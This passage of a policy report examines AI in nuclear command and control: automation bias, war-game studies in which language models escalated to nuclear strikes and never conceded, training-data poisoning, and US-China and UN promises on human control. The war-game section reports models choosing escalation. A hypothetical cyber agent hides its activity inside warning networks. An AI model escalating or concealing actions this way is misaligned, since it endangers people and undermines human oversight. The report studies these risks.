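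Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to three deaths, partly because crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

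Evidence from other professions is also mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites a review that found that under-reliance on AI was more common than over-reliance. It also cites an experiment in which physicians abandoned correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

A nuclear warning system's reliability would probably encourage operators to trust it too much. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Similarly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Nuclear equipment has to pass demanding tests and may then run for years without a serious mistake. Its operators would have good reasons to trust it and almost no practice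 in recognising when it is wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models would mostly be used as advisers. Researchers have studied the models' recommendations by having them play national leaders in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from the GPT-4 period and found that all of them escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are long out of date, but the study set the pattern for later work.

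In the most widely reported recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns (Payne, 2026). Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for limited strikes in the disputed area. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which would begin a full-scale nuclear war.

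| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played one side of twelve games and both sides of another, so its percentages come from only 14 appearances. Gemini's 7 percent is a single all-out war, which it chose. GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two wars, both accidental. To imitate accidents, Payne's game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, and both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to counting such accidents as the models' behaviour. Payne identifies the two wars as accidents, but the percentages for the lower levels may also include accidental moves.

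Press coverage added to the confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95 percent figure for nuclear threats, although the figure also applies to actual use. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* (Jacobs) treats the accidents, which occurred in 86 percent of games, as evidence that the models went further than their own reasoning called for.

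Payne's findings about deadlines may matter more than his totals. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. No model made even a symbolic concession in any game, although eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender.

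*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

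Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 choices by the two sides together. If a model chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, nuclear weapons would appear in almost half of such games. Payne's models also faced an opponent, had territory to win or lose and, in some scenarios, were warned that the opportunity might not come again.

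The way researchers set up a game can greatly affect how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a contest over an invented resource, where one side had nuclear weapons and won by using them. Some models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of these models recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

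League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. They ran their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The escalation could come from Cold War strategy texts in the training data, the rules of the game or the wording of the instructions. Each cause would need a different remedy, and if the rules are the cause, a deployed model might not have the problem.

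These games therefore cannot predict how a deployed system would behave. A military would use a particular version of a model with its own instructions, documents and tools, and staff would ask it for analysis rather than put it in charge of a country. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs separate testing. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. But they cite an earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

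Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). For an adviser, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some tries and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer in a hurry would probably ask only once, and wouldn't know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice.

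Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive an AI-generated list of responses that omits more creative solutions. The prepared options in the president's black book could have the same gap, but planners have months to notice it. A model could produce new options during a crisis, when there might be no time to check what was missing.

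### Corrupted data and intruders

The error rates discussed so far apply when nobody is trying to cause an error. An opponent who could corrupt a system would choose when it failed, so peacetime tests would be little help in estimating how often that might happen.

An attacker could mislead a model by tampering with its training data. They might add mislabelled images so that the finished model ignored launchers with a certain pattern on the roof. The model would still score well in tests, because the testers' images would not contain the pattern. An attacker could also deceive a model in use, for example with decoys or false radar signals. The obvious military purpose of either method would be to hide an attack. But a country that confused an opponent's software only to protect its own launchers could accidentally cause a false alarm.

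An attacker could also try to deceive the people who decide. Shanahan suggests that faked audio or video of a leader, or disinformation written by language models, could distort the signs that analysts watch for before an attack. This would make an attack seem more likely before anyone considered the sensor data, without any tampering with the sensors. A third country or a terrorist group could attempt this without access to any nuclear network.

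An AI agent that carried out cyber operations by itself would add another danger, because its operators might not know which systems it had entered. Suppose one side sends an agent to spy on the other's conventional command network, and the agent follows a connection its operators did not know about into a computer that also handles nuclear warnings. It might change data or disable a link while trying to hide its activity. If the victim then lost contact with a warning site during a crisis and found a foreign program in the system, it could conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Officials on the attacking side would not have intended this and might be unable to explain it in time.

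This scenario is an inference, and no such intrusion into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is publicly known. But it could happen wherever conventional and nuclear forces share satellites or command posts, and that risk is one reason for proposals to ban autonomous cyberattacks against NC3.

Defensive AI could help to find such an agent. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that work to bring AI into the cybersecurity of American NC3 continues, although nuclear uses of AI overall are a low priority at the Pentagon for now. But a defensive program allowed to disconnect suspicious computers could itself cut off a warning site. A person watching the network might need to approve any disconnection, even if the delay gave an intruder more time.

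### The case that AI would reduce error

People also make mistakes without AI, and the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their computer. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can compare thousands of signals in the time an analyst needs for one. Shanahan, despite his warnings, accepts that AI could improve early warning and make detection more consistent.

The Bayes example also understates the value of a better warning system. A tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce them from one in 27 years to one in about 270, giving leaders far fewer chances to make a terrible mistake, even though an alarm on an ordinary day would still have only a 9 percent chance of being real. A president could also use the minutes saved by faster software to wait for radar confirmation, call an adviser or telephone the other capital.

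Leaders might not use the minutes this way. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar whom Jacobs quotes, expects very short timelines to give planners stronger reasons to rely on AI. Leaders could then spend the extra time considering more AI-generated options instead of whether the attack was real.

Proving that a new system is better would also be slow. If it runs for n days without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n per day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. They could save time by testing the software on old recordings, but those would not include every kind of weather, exercise or crisis that could occur. Any retraining would restart the count. Even a long peacetime test would not show how well the system would detect a real attack.

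These limits are a reason to use AI more to question alarms than to confirm them. A separate model, with its own data, could be used to check for innocent explanations, such as sunlight on clouds or a scheduled space launch, and the officers on duty could review the evidence. If the model mistook a real attack for a false alarm, leaders might wait too long and lose their silo missiles. The United States could still retaliate with its submarines at sea. Chinese leaders are less sure that they could retaliate after such a mistake, so they would find it harder to accept a system that could delay their response.

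## What Washington and Beijing have promised about human control

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control. This is the only promise about AI and nuclear weapons that appears in both governments' published accounts. It covers only the decision itself, but AI could mislead a leader at any earlier stage, so a promise that also covered those stages would give more protection. Two years after the Lima meeting, an American official described a wider agreement between Trump and Xi, but neither government included it in a written statement after their talks.

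### From Geneva to Lima

In January 2021, before the talks began, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that nuclear-armed states affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted the United States to hold separate discussions with China and Russia about AI's effect on crises.

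Biden and Xi agreed to work on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials also met that month to discuss nuclear arms control. China declined to continue the nuclear talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The AI talks therefore went ahead without parallel talks on nuclear weapons.

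The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but neither put people who run nuclear forces in charge of them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, and that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

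Washington and Beijing also seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate diplomacy, treating AI as another subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship. The Americans wanted a specialist channel for managing risk. The meeting produced no concrete understanding on AI, and the Asia Society judged that the Lima promise was still the only one in mid-2026.

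Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and each government published its own summary. According to the White House, they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its website, reports that they stressed "human control, instead of AI," over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

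The extra words in the Chinese version could matter for a nuclear launch system that is automated but doesn't use AI. The Soviet Perimeter system ran on fixed rules, and a modern copy might contain nothing that its owner would call AI. The White House wording would still apply to it, because a machine would be taking control from people. A government that wanted to build such a system could argue that the Xinhua wording was only about AI. The argument would be weak, since both versions include "human control", but it is possible only because there are two summaries instead of a single signed text.

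In a briefing that the White House published, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never reach agreement on anything in these fields. He described the Lima agreement as nuclear risk reduction, the set of practices that help governments avoid mistakes. He distinguished this from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

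If Sullivan is right that nobody was close to automating the decision, the promise did not require either side to stop anything. Yet GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that China had resisted it for months. A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since Beijing's recent refusal to sign the outcome of a conference in Seoul. Sullivan said only that the two sides had not reached the agreement at Woodside but now had.

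The Seoul document was broader than the Lima promise, because it called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Beijing may have objected to that breadth but accepted a promise that covered only the decision itself. Or it may have preferred to deal with Washington directly. The public evidence fits either explanation, but a negotiator who wanted to extend the Lima promise to warning and advice would need to know which was right.

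Sullivan admitted that Trump's team had not assured him it would carry the agreement forward. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped to lead it both lapsed when the administration changed. The promise did not depend on the channel or the post, and neither government is known to have withdrawn it.

### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, after two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this gap remarkable, given how quickly AI was developing and how many incidents involved the most advanced systems (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

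Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that the September talks would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. They took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues. Responsibility for AI had moved from security officials and diplomats towards trade negotiators.

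The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists two of them. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not limit it to future, more powerful systems.

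The incident channel might help in a crisis caused by AI. If an American cyber agent strayed into a Chinese computer that handled missile warnings, Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify a message or what the message would have to contain. In mid-November the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A message about a missile-warning computer would have to reach a military command centre within minutes, so it might arrive too late if it went to an economic ministry first.

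In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent presented the dialogue as already established. According to a Reuters report carried in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. None of the reported aims mentioned nuclear weapons.

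It is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November, two days before the summit, EconoTimes, a minor outlet, described it as still to come. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but Reuters and VOA reported no separate session of the dialogue in their summit coverage. No public account shows American and Chinese officials using the dialogue to discuss nuclear command.

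### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a declaration. Published accounts of what was said about AI and nuclear weapons differ considerably.

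| Account | Content | Military AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 20 November | He and Xi will set up "joint guardrails" on AI | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Bessent, 20 November | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Declaration with Russia, 19 November | The three countries will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks | None reported | Yes |

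Bessent gave the fullest account in an interview with CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and reports that he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

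These three descriptions imply quite different agreements. "Any military decisions" could include a drone's choice of route. "Major military actions" is much narrower, and an agreement about how an operation is "launched" might not require anyone to supervise it afterwards. A nuclear strike would be a major action on any reading, so Bessent's agreement would overlap with the Lima statement and also cover large conventional operations.

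"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who typed in a list of targets would be involved in an attack that software then timed and directed. Bessent did not say whether a large defensive operation would count as "major". If Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, fired hundreds of interceptors at a Chinese salvo, people would have only minutes to approve each shot.

Xinhua's account neither confirms nor contradicts him. In the version published by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi was making an appeal, not reporting something the leaders had agreed. He was speaking about AI in general, and the phrase could express concern about commercial models escaping their developers as well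 as about weapons.

Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he told reporters the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore have guardrails. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be in place. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the remark was at least a change of tone.

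VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Bessent's wording alone would not prevent such dependence, since a person would still be involved.

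Lima therefore remains the firmest joint promise, although the one Bessent described would cover more. Both governments published the Lima sentence in nearly the same words within about a day. The record from Shenzhen consists of one American official's spoken summary and a Chinese text that does not mention the military. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, where they could put an agreement in writing.

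The declaration with Russia covers nuclear weapons but has no reported connection to AI. The three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and China ended November with two sets of talks planned, one on AI and one on nuclear risk, but neither has a published agenda that includes AI in nuclear command.

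### What each text covers

Each government has also made promises of its own, and the American ones are more detailed. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. This wording covers the warning and advice that inform the decision, as well as the launch crews who carry it out.

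Congress wrote a narrower principle into Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key, so a system that launched unless an officer stopped it would fail this test. The principle covers how the president's decision is carried out, but not what he is told before making it.

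In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the human-in-the-loop policy in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. This settles the doubt Saalman raised in February, at least for declared policy.

The administration also changed the wording, dropping the phrase "all actions critical to" and promising to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new version looks stricter in one respect, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical, but it may be weaker in another. The old version required a person at every critical action, while the new one could mean only that a person takes part somewhere in the process of informing the president. A planner who wanted to automate part of the warning process would probably prefer the 2026 wording, though the administration may have intended no change.

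China's own published policy is less specific about nuclear weapons. China says in its November 2025 white paper on arms control that people must bear "ultimate responsibility", and that human control of "all relevant weapons systems" is needed to prevent "unauthorized actions". That would seem to include nuclear missiles, but China does not say so, or say whether a radar or a planning program counts as part of a weapons system.

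The table compares these texts across the six stages of the command chain. "Assumed" means that the text treats the president as the decision-maker but contains no separate promise that the president will decide.

| | Lima, 2024 | US posture review, 2022 | Section 1638, 2025 act | US treaty report, May 2026 | Chinese white paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | No | Only if critical | No | Unclear | Unclear |
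| Assessment | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Advice | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Decision | Yes | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Only "ultimate responsibility" |
| Transmission | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Delivery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nuclear weapons are "relevant" |
| Whom it binds | Both governments, politically | US executive branch, until a president changes the policy | US government, as policy stated in law | US executive branch, politically | China, politically |

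The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which American policy already leaves to a human, so it adds little for the United States except a promise to China. It adds much more for China, because the Arms Control Association's July 2026 list of national commitments has only two Chinese entries, Lima and the white paper, and only Lima mentions nuclear weapons. China's specific public promise about AI and nuclear use therefore consists of a few words in the summary of a meeting with President Biden, who has since left office.

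Outsiders can cite the published American policy when an American official seems to be departing from it, but they have almost no Chinese policy to cite. This difference does not show that China is more willing to automate. China's separate storage of warheads already requires several human steps between a warning and a launch.

The American texts also cover human control over ending a nuclear war, which the Lima statement does not. A president who had ordered a strike might want to hold back the weapons still on submarines and bombers while he sought a ceasefire. If software could continue the attack without him, he would not control the decision to stop, even though he had ordered the strike.

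None of the texts would be easy to enforce. A president can replace a posture review, and neither the 2022 review nor the 2026 report limits the president's authority to order a launch. Only Congress can change Section 1638, but the section states what policy "should" be and does not forbid any particular system. The Lima commitment has no provision for checking compliance. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of human control among the major nuclear powers and no active discussions on how to put it into practice.

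### AI that ranks strike options

Suppose a program ranks prepared strike plans by estimating the damage each would do and how the enemy might respond, and the president chooses from the top three. This would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a person makes the decision. Section 1638 would not apply, because the ranking comes before the president's decision and plays no part in executing it. China would have no reason to treat a similar planning program as a weapons system under its white paper.

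Only the American promise about "informing" would require anything of a ranking program. Presumably, an officer at Strategic Command would have to approve sending the program's list to the president. In Blair's timetable, the whole advice stage lasts about six minutes, so the officer could check that the list was not absurd but could hardly repeat the analysis.

A stricter reading would apply to the options that the president never sees. If the program showed him three of twenty plans, it would have rejected seventeen. Each rejection could be an action critical to informing him, and the 2022 wording would then require a person to review them all. Under the 2026 wording, an official could argue that one person approving the final list was enough. The simplest way to satisfy either version would be to show the president or his advisers every option and mark the ones the software preferred.

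### AI that confirms an attack

A model that combines satellite and radar data could produce a false, high-confidence warning of incoming missiles. If the officers on duty passed it to the US president and he ordered retaliation, he would start a nuclear war without breaking the Lima promise. Xi could likewise break China's no-first-use pledge by mistake while respecting what he told Biden about human control.

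American policy is more helpful here because assessment is plainly part of informing the president, so a person would have to authorise the confidence rating. The model could not send it directly to the president's screen. But an officer who received only the fused result would have no separate evidence for approving or rejecting the rating, unlike Petrov, who could check the satellite warning against radar.

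The promises become harder to interpret if leaders give their orders in advance. A president might order his forces to retaliate as soon as an AI model's output indicated an attack with high confidence. The launch would then depend on that output, and nobody would consider whether it was correct. The president could still claim that he had made the decision himself and had used the model only to establish the facts. Most people would probably say that such an order breaks the Lima promise. The two governments have not said whether human control requires a new decision each time. Agreeing on an answer would clarify the promise more than adding more principles would.

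Section 1638 offers some protection against such an order if crews must still act to carry it out. But their instruction would be based on a warning they could not check, and the law does not require them to check it. China's white paper would prohibit "unauthorized actions", but a launch under a standing order from the Central Military Commission would be authorised.

### An uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear warhead

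A drone aircraft or submarine armed with a nuclear weapon would not necessarily violate the Lima commitment to human control just because it has no crew. Ballistic missiles have no crew either. A drone that stayed on patrol until it received a coded order from the president, and then flew to a target he had chosen, would satisfy the commitment in the same way as a missile.

A drone might carry its warhead for weeks before anyone decided to use it, so engineers would have to choose what it did if it lost contact with its commanders. If it came home or disarmed itself, people would keep control, but the deterrent would be less reliable. If it attacked after a set period without contact, its owner could discourage an enemy from cutting the link, but a broken radio might then start a nuclear war. The second design would be very hard to reconcile with the Lima promise.

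The American rules on execution are stricter than the Lima commitment in this case. A drone would remove the crews who now carry out a launch order, perhaps leaving only the staff who send it. It is debatable whether one officer pressing "send" is enough "positive human action" for Section 1638. If software passed the president's choice straight to the drone, with no one else acting, that arrangement would almost certainly conflict with the principle.

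China's wording in the white paper, human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", also fits this case better than the other two. A drone that could release its warhead without an order would be a weapons system outside human control, if China counts nuclear weapons among the relevant systems. A lock that opens only with a code from the Central Military Commission could satisfy the wording, which does not cover how the commission should decide to send the code.

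### Why conventional weapons have another standard

The United States does not require a human in the loop for all its weapons. Under the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", people may exercise that judgment before the weapon acts. For example, a ship's captain who expects a missile attack may decide when and where the guns can fire automatically. No one then approves each shot, because the missiles could hit before a sailor had time to do so.

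The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon vary human supervision with the weapon and the situation. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone looking for vehicles in a town. This flexibility has risks, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed, but requiring approval for every shot would make some defences useless. However, a government can insist that a person authorise every nuclear launch, because there would be few such decisions and each would have enormous consequences.

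If "involved" in Bessent's account of Shenzhen means that people must approve every military decision AI makes, the United States would have to give up automatic defences it already uses. If it means that a commander exercises judgement at some point, the agreement would fit existing American policy and might change little. The second meaning is more likely, since Bessent gave no sign that the Pentagon would have to withdraw anything.

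The looser of the two standards, human judgement, would apply to a loitering conventional weapon that found and destroyed a Chinese mobile launcher, even if the launcher carried a nuclear missile. A commander might approve a search area and let the weapon choose its targets inside it. Software could then destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone in the United States having decided to use nuclear weapons, and Washington would not have broken any of its written promises about them.

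## Efforts among more than two states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a promise between Washington and Beijing leaves out seven of them. Since 2022 governments have tried to agree on wider commitments at nuclear treaty conferences, at summits on military AI and at the United Nations. None of the resulting texts is legally binding, and China has not joined any that calls for human control over more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

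### A British, French and American formula

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. At the treaty's review conference in August 2022, the three Western powers submitted a joint working paper promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. Two months later, the Biden administration used nearly the same words, which also cover warning and advice, in its Nuclear Posture Review.

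The working paper stated the policy of the three governments that submitted it. They remained free to change that policy, and the paper placed no obligation on Russia or China.

The United Kingdom had already pledged in its own defence AI strategy, in June 2022, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase leaves British forces free to use AI in those systems. France relies on the joint paper, which it cited again in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference.

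In 2023 the United States tried to spread the formula through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the original draft contained the nuclear sentence but the published version does not. He does not explain the change. The United States may have dropped the sentence to get more signatures from countries that had no interest in endorsing anyone's nuclear policy. China and India did not join anyway, according to Saalman, and Kimball reports that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled in Trump's second term.

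### The summits on military AI

The nuclear sentence had more success at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments issued a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. Saalman counts 58 signatories for the first and 63 for the second. The blueprint, which the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed, repeated the 2022 formula almost word for word.

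The blueprint is not binding, and neither China nor India signed it. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Saalman writes that neither China nor India joined the 2023 text in The Hague, but press reports at the time named China as a signatory. If the press reports are right, China was willing to sign a general text at a REAIM summit and declined only the one that dealt with nuclear command.

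The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, did not win over the largest military powers. Kimball says the process lacks American, Russian and Chinese support. For the United States this is a retreat, because it had endorsed the Seoul text. Kimball also thinks the summits cover too many subjects, from AI safety to autonomous weapons, to deal properly with nuclear operations.

### What the General Assembly adopted

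At the United Nations, disarmament proposals go to the General Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. Assembly resolutions are generally not legally binding, but they can shape norms and prepare the ground for negotiations, as Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* explains.

The UN General Assembly's first relevant resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, covered military AI in general. The Assembly encouraged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for the draft and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

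A follow-up resolution in 2025 (80/58) arranged three days of informal talks. It passed by 167 votes to 5, but this time the United States voted no. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The objection was to where the talks might lead, since three days of talks could hardly create such a regime.

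According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the talks in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 were the first of their kind under UN auspices. Kimball calls them inconclusive.

In October 2025, Mexico proposed a draft UN General Assembly resolution that directly addressed AI in nuclear weapons. The UN record lists the other original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

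In it, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This is broader than the Lima statement because it applies to the whole command chain and, as the word "including" shows, also to systems without AI, such as a modern copy of Perimeter.

The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to affirm that their command systems will not initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It asks them to report voluntarily on how they are doing this, "without prejudice to national security", an exception that a government could use to withhold almost all useful information.

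### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. For the two general resolutions, the UN summaries name only the states that opposed or abstained, so the table marks the other nuclear-armed states "yes or absent". For resolution 80/23, the summary names only the opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so the last column shows the three that did not oppose it as abstaining.

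| State | Military AI, 2024 (committee vote on 79/239) | Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | AI in nuclear command, 2025 (80/23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| China | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No |
| France | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No |
| India | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
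| Pakistan | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| Israel | Yes or absent | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No |

China, the United States, Britain and France all declined to vote for the nuclear resolution, even though it cites their own commitments with approval. The preamble takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima, and of the British and French policy on "informing and executing" decisions.

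On 31 October, France explained its votes on the nuclear resolutions, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States (France's *Explanation of vote* (2025)). Three days later, the American delegate referred to that statement and added that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but China's and Russia's failure to engage in meaningful arms control, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). The remark was about nuclear diplomacy in general. Klare connects the American vote on the AI text to the distrust of global governance that Washington had expressed about military AI.

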